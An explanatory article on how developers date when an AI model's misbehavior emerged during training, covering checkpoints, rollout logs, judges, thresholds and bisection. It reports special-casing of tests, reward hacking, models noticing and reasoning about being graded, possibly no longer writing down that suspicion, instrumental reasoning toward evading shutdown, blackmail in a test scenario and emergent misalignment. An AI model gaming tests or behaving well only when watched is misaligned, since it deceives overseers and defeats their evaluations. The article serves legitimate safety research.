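# Dating when an AI model's misbehavior emerged in training, from checkpoints, logs and provenance records

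## What it means to date a misbehavior

Dating a misbehavior means finding when an unwanted behavior appeared during a language model's training, and using that date to look for its cause. Developers do this after they notice the behavior. One such behavior is special-casing, in which a model writes code that returns the values a test expects instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did this.

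A language model's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that together determine how likely each next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Engineers therefore can't search it for a faulty line, as they could with ordinary software. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small steps, without recording which behavior each step produced. The most useful records a developer can keep are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at successive points in training. Engineers can run the same test on each checkpoint and see where the results change.

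### The phases of a training run

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and each starting from the previous phase's weights. Dating a misbehavior is difficult mostly because these weights carry over, so what a model learns in one phase can first appear in its behavior several phases later.

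Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives text from the web, books, code and scientific papers, predicts each next token, and has its weights adjusted slightly to make the actual next token more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this phase covered about 5.5 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining and the two shorter phases after it took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

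Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base version of Llama 3.1 prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush and then continues into executive orders and calendar trivia. An investigator therefore cannot ask a base model whether it would cheat, and has to write a text in which cheating would be one natural continuation. Besides checkpoints, pretraining leaves behind the training text. If the developer fixed and recorded the order of that text, an investigator can tell which documents the model saw between any two checkpoints.

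Midtraining has no standard definition. Roughly, it is a shorter phase with the same kind of objective as pretraining, but on more specialized material, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions and answers, mixed with general text. It leaves the same kinds of evidence as pretraining, with two complications. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning in this phase of Olmo 3, so the model was trained on something like an assistant's behavior before the training intended to make it an assistant. They also ran two midtraining runs of the 32B model in parallel and merged the results, so a tendency in the merged checkpoint could have come from either run. They then trained the model on long documents to extend the amount of text it can handle at once.

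Everything after that is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, still token by token. An investigator can search the SFT dataset for instances of the misbehavior. Preference training works on whole responses. It takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the model toward that one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Here the investigator can count how often the answer marked as better was the one that showed the misbehavior. A preference dataset can favor flattery, for instance, even if nobody would call any single example in it wrong.

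In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When the scorer is a program, such as a set of tests that runs the model's code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment against a program. For an investigator, the larger difference is that in RL the model writes the responses during training. The evidence is therefore a log of rollouts, which are recorded attempts with their reasoning, actions and rewards, along with the code that computed the rewards, which an engineer can read for loopholes.

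RL has also grown. Lambert estimates that all post-training took about 5 percent of the compute used for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, and he expects the share to keep rising. A longer RL phase gives a misbehavior more time to develop, so "it appeared during RL" dates it less precisely.

The order of phases varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the public checkpoints of several open models. Apertus 1.5 went through RL before preference training and then a final alignment phase, while one line of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to RL with no SFT. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, add a phase after RL in which several teacher models guide the student on text the student has written. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, puts tasks with hard, checkable rewards before those with softer, judged rewards to shorten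 the model's exposure to reward hacking, which means earning reward by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Because the order varies, "after SFT" can mean quite different things for two models, and a date is of little use without the training recipe.

### What there is to look back at

A checkpoint is the most flexible kind of evidence, because an investigator can run new tests on it years later. How precisely checkpoints can date a misbehavior depends on how far apart they were saved. In the OLMo 2 training runs for *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the software saved the model every 1,000 updates in midtraining and SFT, every 500 in preference training and every 200 in RL. An investigator who wants to resume training from a checkpoint, not just test it, will also want the optimizer state, which holds the running averages that the training algorithm uses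 to set the size of its next step.

Investigators cannot use rollouts to run new tests on the model, but rollouts record what it did during training, often at moments that no checkpoint covers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the machines that generate rollouts receive updated weights separately from the process that saves checkpoints. A log can therefore contain rollouts from versions of the model that no longer exist.

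An evaluation history is the dated results of the same tests on successive checkpoints or releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the company generally tests several "snapshots" for dangerous capabilities during training, and considers the trend along with the results for the release candidate. It also mentions side versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" one without safeguards. A history that mixed results from such a version with those from the main line would show jumps that never happened. An evaluation history also covers only what someone thought to test at the time.

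The remaining kind is the provenance record, which lists the data, reward code, task environments and earlier models that went into a checkpoint. Earlier models are included because they increasingly generate the training data. Anthropic states that it trained Opus 5 partly on synthetic data from other models, so a habit seen in Opus 5 might have begun in one of them. A company's provenance records also tend to cover only its own work. *Rufus-Air* starts from another developer's base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and Liu and colleagues point out that most models released this way come without their pretraining data or a full account of how they were trained.

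### Four dates for one habit

Suppose a company trains a coding model. In March, during midtraining, the model is trained on a large collection of student projects, many of which just return the answers that the grading program checks for. From then on, there is a small chance that the model will do the same when it cannot solve a problem and can see the tests. It is first given such a problem on April 2, the second day of RL, when in one rollout among thousands it hard-codes an answer and receives full reward. Nobody reads that rollout. The model goes on sale in May. On June 3, a customer complains that a function works only for the inputs in the test file. Engineers agree to count the habit as present if its rate is above 5 percent, then test the saved checkpoints on a fixed set of coding problems. The rate is 2 percent at the April 9 checkpoint and 9 percent at the April 12 checkpoint.

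The emergence of special-casing can reasonably be dated to March, April 2, the days between April 9 and April 12, or June 3.

The disposition formed in March. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have arisen. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Since nothing has to happen when a disposition forms, its date always has to be inferred. The engineers could support their date by giving hard problems with visible tests to checkpoints from before and after the student projects. They would still be reasoning from a sample of outputs, and, as *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues, outputs under sampled conditions are not enough to identify the dispositions behind them.

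An early checkpoint might return a constant because it is too weak to write the function, which would look like special-casing in the results table but have a different explanation. Philosophers describe a similar case, in which a foam dish is not fragile but a neighbor tears it up whenever he hears it struck.

April 2 is the date of the first occurrence, which can be recovered only if the company kept its rollouts. This date depends heavily on how many attempts the model makes. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 500 problems will miss the misbehavior about 95 percent of the time, while an RL run that generates 2,000 rollouts per step will produce an example every five steps on average. The first occurrence in the log may therefore be only the first day anyone drew enough samples.

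The onset of a misbehavior is the point at which its measured rate first exceeds a stated threshold. Here, that happened between April 9 and April 12. Checkpoints can only show that the onset fell between two dates, so it should be reported as an onset interval, running from the last checkpoint below the threshold to the first one above it. The engineers chose the threshold, and if they had chosen 10 percent, the April 12 checkpoint would have counted as clean.

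Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a behavioral shift a little differently, as a change between neighboring checkpoints that exceeds a threshold. In their example, three successive versions of a medical model recommend emergency care in 85, 90 and 20 percent of urgent cases. With a threshold of ten points, only the drop from 90 to 20 percent counts as a shift. This definition catches sudden changes but misses slow ones. A habit that gained two points per checkpoint would never count as a shift, even though it would pass 5 percent three checkpoints after starting from zero.

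The developer noticed the misbehavior on June 3. The date of discovery is usually the easiest to establish, and it mostly reflects how closely people were watching. An incident can go unnoticed for a long time even at a company that searches carefully. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic found an incident that dated from January.

### Why the date is not the cause

The special-casing habit had two causes. The data the model was trained on in March made it likely to try special-casing, and RL then rewarded those attempts, which drove the rate up. A reward can only reinforce attempts that the model makes. An investigator who knew only that RL began on April 1 and that the habit took off within two weeks would blame the reward alone.

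How far this generalizes is disputed. One of Verma's chapters is titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", which would mean that most habits that surface in RL were there before it. Lambert is more cautious, and thinks the view that post-training draws out what is already in the base model probably holds only for light post-training, not for the heavy post-training done at the frontier. If Lambert is right, some misbehaviors are new in RL, and the only way to tell whether a given one is new is to examine checkpoints from before RL.

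Sometimes a training phase gives a model the opportunity to misbehave without changing its tendency to do so. A model that has only ever chatted cannot delete a file. If a new training environment or a new test gives it a command line, it may delete one on the first day, out of carelessness it already had. Its measured rate of misbehavior then jumps when it gets the tool. Safety training can also make a tendency seem newer than it is. A model whose safety training covers the usual situations may behave well in all of them while the old tendency remains, just as most philosophers would say that a fragile glass in packing material is still fragile, though it will not break when struck. If later training weakens the effect of the safety training, the misbehavior will seem to begin then.

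The distinction matters because different explanations of a misbehavior call for different repairs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for why Claude 4 models tended to resort to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. The behavioral training might have accidentally encouraged it. It might have been a bad generalization from some other part of training. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on habits from its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction about treacherous machines. They came to favor the third explanation. Nearly all of the relevant safety training was chat without tools, while the scenario gave the model tools to use.

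Each explanation implies a different history. If a bad reward created the habit, checkpoints from before RL should show little of it, even under the conditions that now bring it out, and the rate should climb as the reward reinforces it. If the habit came from pretraining and safety training never reached it, it should already be visible in early checkpoints, provided that someone tests them in the setting that safety training didn't cover. These expectations are rough because a reward can amplify a habit that came from pretraining, as it did in the invented case. Working out how much each phase contributed requires knowing what the model would have done without that phase. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a phase's effect in these terms.

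But even a rough history can save a developer from repairing the wrong thing. Correcting a reward function and rerunning RL is a fairly small job. All of Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days. A developer who concludes that the problem came from the pretraining text must either repeat the 47 days of training before that or find later training that reliably overrides what the model learned in them.

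## Testing saved checkpoints again to find the onset

Retesting saved checkpoints requires no access to the training data or reward code, so outside researchers can do it for any model whose developer has published its checkpoints. But any difference between two test runs can look like a change in the model.

### Running one test on every checkpoint

The investigator first chooses a fixed set of test problems. These should recreate the conditions in which the misbehavior appeared, for example by pairing difficult coding tasks with visible tests. None should have been in the training data, since a model that has memorized a solution can solve the problem without a shortcut.

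The prompts should stay the same too, although early checkpoints often can't produce usable answers to them. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests, to checkpoints from pretraining through RL to find when the model began remarking that it might be under test. The prompts required reasoning in a marked format, and the share of outputs that followed it rose from 0 to 68 percent over pretraining. When more outputs contain readable reasoning, there are more places for such a remark to appear, so they calculated the pretraining rates both over all outputs and over only those in the right format. The equivalent for special-casing would be to calculate a separate rate over only the programs that run.

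The sampling settings include the length limit, the number of rollouts per problem and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next token, so it answers a given problem the same way every time. A habit that has a 30 percent chance of appearing on a problem at a higher temperature may then appear in every rollout or in none. Measuring its rate therefore requires a temperature above zero and several rollouts per problem.

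The last thing to hold fixed is the judge, the program or model that decides whether an output contains the misbehavior. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for remarks about being tested in Olmo 3's answers to an honesty test. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 0 to 3, with instructions to pick the lower score when in doubt. For the 32B model, the share of answers scoring above 0 was 0.9 percent for the base model, 3.4 percent after SFT, 3.8 percent after DPO and 6.1 percent after RL. When they had the same answers scored from 0 to 100, 15 percent of the base model's answers scored above 0, as did more than half of those from each later checkpoint. Both scales show a rise from the base model to the SFT checkpoint. But a 5 percent threshold puts the onset in RL on the 0-to-3 scale and before SFT on the 0-to-100 scale.

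Prompts and judges together can change a curve's direction. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that remarks about testing fell sharply after DPO, but the drop hardly appears in Heidari and colleagues' results.

A judge model hosted by another company can also become unavailable. Bharadwaj and Kirk reported in an early draft that they had lost access to GPT-5-mini partway through the project and that other models had scored some of the checkpoints. A reader objected that the change of judge might explain part of a jump in the results, and Bharadwaj and Kirk replied that the published results use one judge throughout. An investigator who keeps all the outputs can rescore them with a new judge.

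After settling these choices, the investigator runs the test on every checkpoint, plots the rate against the training step, applies a threshold and reports the onset interval. The date depends on the test as well as the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper on models that turn broadly bad after narrow training, reports that the score on a test for insecure code rose above its baseline before scores on tests for other bad behavior did.

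### A rise and fall in Olmo 3

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) applied this procedure to the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding oversight. They asked whether RLVR makes a model more inclined to seek these means.

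The InstrumentalEval test has 76 written scenarios that give a model the chance to reason its way toward evading shutdown, hacking a system, copying itself, hiding unwanted behavior, deceiving someone or pretending to be aligned. Each checkpoint answered every scenario once, at temperature zero. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for such reasoning, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as positive. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same answers.

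| Checkpoint | Positive tasks (of 76) | Rate | 95% interval | Tasks on which the judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 57 |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 49 |
| RL step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% | 50 |
| RL step 75 | 31 | 40.8% | 29.0–51.3% | 44 |
| RL step 100 | 28 | 36.8% | 26.3–48.7% | 48 |
| RL step 125 | 27 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% | 49 |
| RL step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% | 50 |
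| RL step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 42 |
| RL step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 47 |
| RL step 350 | 28 | 36.8% | 26.3–47.4% | 48 |
| RL step 450 | 27 | 35.5% | 25.0–46.1% | 49 |
| RL step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% | 53 |
| RL step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 59 |
| RL step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% | 10.5–27.6% | 61 |
| RL step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% | 63 |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 67 |

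The rate rose from 25.0 percent after SFT to 38.2 percent after DPO and 46.1 percent at RL step 200, then fell to 11.8 percent in the final model. Comparing only the SFT and final models would have shown a drop and missed the earlier rise. Alparslan and colleagues compared only those two stages for the 32B model, where the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent.

The researchers also checked whether the wording of the prompts, 41 of which sounded overtly harmful, could explain the pattern. Wording accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and scores still dropped from SFT to the final model after the researchers removed the part that tracked harmful wording.

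### Thresholds and change-points

With these results, a threshold of 30 percent places the onset in preference training, 40 percent places it between RL steps 50 and 75, and 45 percent places it between RL steps 175 and 200. An investigator who chose the threshold after seeing the curve could therefore place the onset in whichever phase they preferred.

A control run makes the choice of cutoff less arbitrary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with matching models trained on secure code, saving checkpoints every five steps. It counted a checkpoint as safe if the insecure-code model did not do significantly worse on an alignment test than its secure-code counterpart.

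Ciaperoni and colleagues used a similar control when they fine-tuned one copy of a small model on bad medical advice and another on good advice. On 93 urgent medical questions, the bad advice made the model recommend urgent care less often, by 9 to 29 percentage points. The good advice had no significant effect, so the drop came from the content of the bad advice and not from fine-tuning itself. Full-scale training runs rarely have a matched control like this.

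Their rule for behavioral shifts can be written in one line. If B(Mₜ) is the measured rate at checkpoint t, a shift occurs there when

|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε

where ε is the threshold. The rule can miss a slow decline as well as slow growth. With ε at 10 points, the Olmo 3 results contain two shifts, both upward, at the DPO checkpoint and at RL step 200. The fall of 34 points after step 200 is the largest change in the study, but it doesn't count, because it was spread over eight checkpoints and the biggest single drop was 9.2 points. If the developer had saved fewer checkpoints, it would have counted. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed early one, as well as with its neighbor, solves this.

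Ciaperoni and colleagues also suggest change-point detection, a family of statistical methods that search a whole series at once for the best place to divide it. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes three elements of any such method: a cost function that measures how poorly the points in each stretch fit together, a way of searching for the division with the lowest cost, and a constraint on the number of divisions.

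These methods can disagree by thousands of training steps. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model for 30,800 steps and used two methods to date when it began to treat grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. One was a version of CUSUM, which picks the checkpoint where the average value afterward differs most from the average before. The other, from the software library ruptures, looked for a change in the whole distribution of values. For sentences with causative verbs, CUSUM gave step 30,000 and ruptures gave step 8,200. Across the nine kinds of sentence that the model got right only late in training, the average was step 20,367 for CUSUM and step 6,994 for ruptures.

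Near either end of a run, one of the two averages in this version of CUSUM comes from very few checkpoints, so noise can easily produce the largest difference there. The method also returns a date for any curve, including one that climbs steadily with no break. A detected change-point is therefore best used to choose where to test more closely.

### How many rollouts a date needs

If an investigator samples 60 rollouts from each checkpoint and the true rate of the misbehavior is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in a checkpoint's sample is 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance is about 70 percent when p is 2 percent and 26 percent when p is 0.5 percent. A sample with no misbehavior is therefore weak evidence that the checkpoint lacks it. Even at a true rate of nearly 5 percent, about one sample in 20 will show none.

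False alarms are just as easy to get. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 2 percent and the threshold is 5 percent, each has about a 3 percent chance of crossing it by producing four or more instances in 60 rollouts. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 48 percent. Since the onset is the first crossing, the investigator would then report an onset in a model whose rate never changed. Fresh rollouts from the suspect checkpoint and its neighbors will usually expose the mistake.

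Error bars help, but the usual formula fails on small tests because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the formula on simulated test results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the results many times, also did poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. If the misbehavior appears in none of 60 rollouts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 6 percent.

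Repeated rollouts on one problem also carry less information than rollouts on different problems. If an investigator runs ten problems six times each, and one problem makes cheating very easy, the model may cheat in all six rollouts of that problem. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters is also unreliable on small tests.

Halving the width of an uncertainty interval takes about four times as many independent observations. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) ran about 7,680 trials on each of four Olmo 3 checkpoints to measure how well the model distinguished sound research methods from incoherent ones. The intervals were narrow enough to show an improvement from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 at the end of extended RL. By contrast, with 76 tasks, most of the intervals for instrumental behavior are about 20 percentage points wide.

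### How firmly the peak can be dated

The timing of the peak at step 200 is uncertain, because a constant rate of 38 percent would fall inside the intervals of all 11 checkpoints from the DPO checkpoint through RL step 600. The height of the peak is also uncertain, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. If the true rate had been 37 percent at all 11 checkpoints and the measurements were independent, the highest would have been about 46 percent on average.

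Every checkpoint was tested on the same tasks, so counting the tasks whose label changed is more informative. Between SFT and DPO, 18 tasks became positive and 8 stopped being positive. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time. Between SFT and step 200, the split was 22 to 6, which would occur less than 1 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because step 200 was singled out only because it had the highest rate. Alparslan and colleagues also fitted a line with a bend at step 200 and found a significant decline after it, but they chose where to put the bend, so the fit can't confirm that the decline began there.

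The evidence for the fall is stronger. The final model's interval lies entirely below the DPO checkpoint's, and in paired tests its scores were significantly lower than those after SFT. GPT-4o's labels support at most a raised rate from about the end of preference training until somewhere past RL step 450, followed by a decline.

The labels are a larger problem. At step 200, the two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, agreed on 42 of the 76 tasks, or 55 percent. A judge that answered "no" to every task would have agreed with GPT-4o on 41. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, Gemini agreed with GPT-4o on exactly as many tasks as such a judge would have, and at the others the difference was at most three tasks. The average gap between the two judges' scores also matched GPT-4o's own average score, at 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 for the final model, as it would if Gemini had given almost every answer a zero.

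The judges agreed on 88 percent of the final model's answers, and Alparslan and colleagues suggest that these answers are easier to classify. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o marked fewer of them positive, which brought it closer to the second judge, which marked almost no answers positive. If so, the evidence for the rise and fall comes only from GPT-4o's judgments.

The rate could also have fallen because the researchers cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length before it answers. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, GPT-4o would have received more unfinished reasoning and fewer final answers.

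### Why bisection fails when the curve rises and falls

Testing every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so engineers may want to use bisection, a standard way to find the change that broke a program. As *Time Travel* (2025) explains, the method starts with an old version that works and a new one that doesn't. An engineer tests the version halfway between them, keeps the half that must contain the fault, and repeats. About ten tests are enough for 1,000 versions. The method assumes that every version before the fault works and every version after it fails.

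Software often violates this assumption. *Finding Regressions in Projects under Version Control Systems* (Bendík, Beneš and Černá, 2017) notes that programmers can introduce a bug, accidentally fix it and then introduce it again. Tests also cause trouble when their results vary between runs, as the results of language model tests usually do.

On the full Olmo 3 series, bisection could not start with a threshold of 30 percent, because the SFT checkpoint and the final model are both below it. If the investigator instead sets the threshold at 37 percent and searches between the SFT checkpoint, which is below it, and RL step 275, which is above it, the middle checkpoint is step 100. Its rate is 36.8 percent, so the search moves later. Step 175 is also below the threshold and step 200 is above it, so bisection puts the onset between those two steps, during RL, even though the rate had already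 crossed 37 percent at the DPO checkpoint.

It is safer to test widely spaced checkpoints across the whole run first, and then bisect within one of the gaps between them. Each step should use enough rollouts that chance is unlikely to misdirect the search.

### When the model recognizes the test

Comparing checkpoints this way assumes that any gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use stays about the same throughout training. There is good evidence that this gap can change within a single training phase.

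*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines checkpoints from the RL that taught the company's reasoning model o3 to solve problems, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of rollouts in which the model reasoned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, even though this RL included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

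They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. In an impossible coding task, for instance, the model wondered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. Metagaming rose on tests of both alignment and ability. Longer reasoning did not explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. When researchers asked the model directly, it also did not become significantly better at telling tests from real use, so it had probably only become more inclined to raise the subject.

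Early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later ones used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever was grading the model. A search for fixed keywords would have missed part of this change, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts to notice it. Anyone using an automated judge across a training run should therefore check its verdicts by hand on early and late checkpoints.

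If a model increasingly suspects that it is being tested, its measured rate of misbehavior can fall even though its underlying tendency is unchanged, which distorts the onset curve. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of rollouts when it suspects nothing and in 5 percent when it suspects a test. If the share of rollouts with suspicion rises from 2 to 20.6 percent, the measured rate falls from 29.5 to 24.9 percent. A drop of that size could hide the start of a real increase. Suspicion could produce a fall like the one from 46 to 12 percent in Olmo 3 only if the model suspected a test in most rollouts, whether or not it wrote that down.

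Heidari and colleagues call the evidence mixed on how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. One group found that remarks about testing had little effect on the answers of open reasoning models, while another found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. In the o3 checkpoints, misbehavior did not generally fall as metagaming rose, and on one test it fluctuated with no significant net change.

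That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can try to please a grader and be wrong about what the grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far beliefs about the grader drive behavior. They took several checkpoints from an o3 RL run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain choice while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The difference between the copies' behavior shows how strongly the model sides with the grader, and this difference tended to increase over RL.

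They then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Beliefs about what graders reward made little difference to the model's honesty at an early checkpoint but a large difference at a late one. A good result on an honesty test is therefore weaker evidence late in such a run than early on, because it may depend on the model's guess that the test rewards honesty.

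An investigator can partly correct for this by marking the rollouts that mention a test and plotting a separate curve for the rest. This split can mislead because a prompt that is obviously a trap may lead the model both to mention a test and to behave well. Bharadwaj and Kirk addressed this by comparing rollouts from the same prompt. Olmo 3 refused harmful requests modestly more often when it mentioned a test, and the gap tended to grow during RL, though unevenly.

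This correction fails if the model stops writing down its suspicions. Metagaming on the record-falsifying test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, between the end of the RL that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied and o3's release. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to mention the grader.

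## Sudden or gradual: experiments in which misbehavior was trained in on purpose

When a developer estimates when a misbehavior emerged in an ordinary training run, nobody can check the estimate. Researchers have therefore trained misbehavior into models on purpose. Since they know what caused it and when they introduced the cause, they can see how long the behavior took to appear and how much the estimated date varies between tests.

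### Emergent misalignment

Most of these experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. For example, when a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

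This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is the intent the examples imply, more than the code itself.

According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, machine learning researchers use "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Emergent misalignment is nearly absent in GPT-4o-mini and reaches about 50 percent in GPT-4.1. The word does not mean that the misalignment appears suddenly during a training run.

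### How the misalignment develops

Betley and colleagues studied this in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They trained some copies on insecure code and others on secure code, and tested checkpoints every 10 steps. At each checkpoint they measured how often the model wrote insecure code and how often its sampled answers to general questions were misaligned. They also recorded the log-probability that the model gave to a misaligned choice of token. For instance, they compared "therapist" with "hitman" after the words "You could consider hiring a". Log-probabilities can reveal changes too small to show up in sampled answers.

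The log-probabilities changed rapidly at first in both groups, so the early change came from something the two kinds of training shared, not from the security holes. After about 40 steps the curves separated. The log-probability of misaligned choices kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code, but leveled off or fell in those trained on secure code. Without the secure-code runs, an investigator could easily have dated the onset too early.

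A steady rise of this kind can still look like a jump in sampled answers. Suppose that a model's log-odds of giving a misaligned answer, x, rise by exactly 1 from each checkpoint to the next, starting at −7. The probability of a misaligned answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 1.8, 4.7, 11.9 and 26.9 percent at seven successive checkpoints. A small test would barely distinguish the first three from zero, and then the rate would seem to take off, although the underlying change was the same size every time.

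Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found mostly smooth growth. In most cases misalignment increased logarithmically, with some fluctuation, as training loss fell. Training loss measures how poorly the model predicts the responses it is learning to imitate. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, but found no run that learned the advice equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. How much a model has learned from the bad data may therefore be a better guide to its misalignment than the number of training steps.

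With a sensitive enough measure, the difference between good and bad training data shows up almost immediately. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calculated how the first training update to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct would change the gap in log-probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer to the same question. In 69 percent of 75 groups of questions, insecure code would push the model further toward the misaligned answer than identical code framed as educational would.

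After 375 steps, however, this difference still did not appear in the sampled answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version. An update on ordinary chat text also moved the log-probability measure in the same direction as insecure code did, and slightly more strongly. The measure can therefore show that two matched runs are separating, but a rise in a single run is weak evidence.

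*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" sometimes predicted misalignment before it was visible in the model's sampled answers.

### Stopping before the onset

If a model learns the task first and becomes misaligned later, a developer could stop training in between. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested this by fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two models became misaligned both times, and three more did so once, so the timing of misalignment could be studied in only seven of the 24 runs.

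On average, the models in those runs had acquired 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping there would have kept at least 90 percent of the skill in five of the seven runs, and 75 and 87 percent in the other two.

Checkpoints were four or five steps apart in a run of about 40 steps, so the onset interval covers roughly a tenth of the run. That precision is a little misleading, because the onset date changed with the seed. The last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

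It moved even more when the test changed. The study used TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, as well as an alignment test made of unfinished sentences. Scores on both tests got significantly worse in five runs.

| Run | Last safe step, alignment test | Last safe step, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 8 |
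| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 32 |

For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the onset falls near the start of training on one test and near the end on the other. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that behaviors closest to the training task degrade first, and that truthfulness is closer to insecure coding than general alignment is. However, truthfulness degraded first in only one of these five runs.

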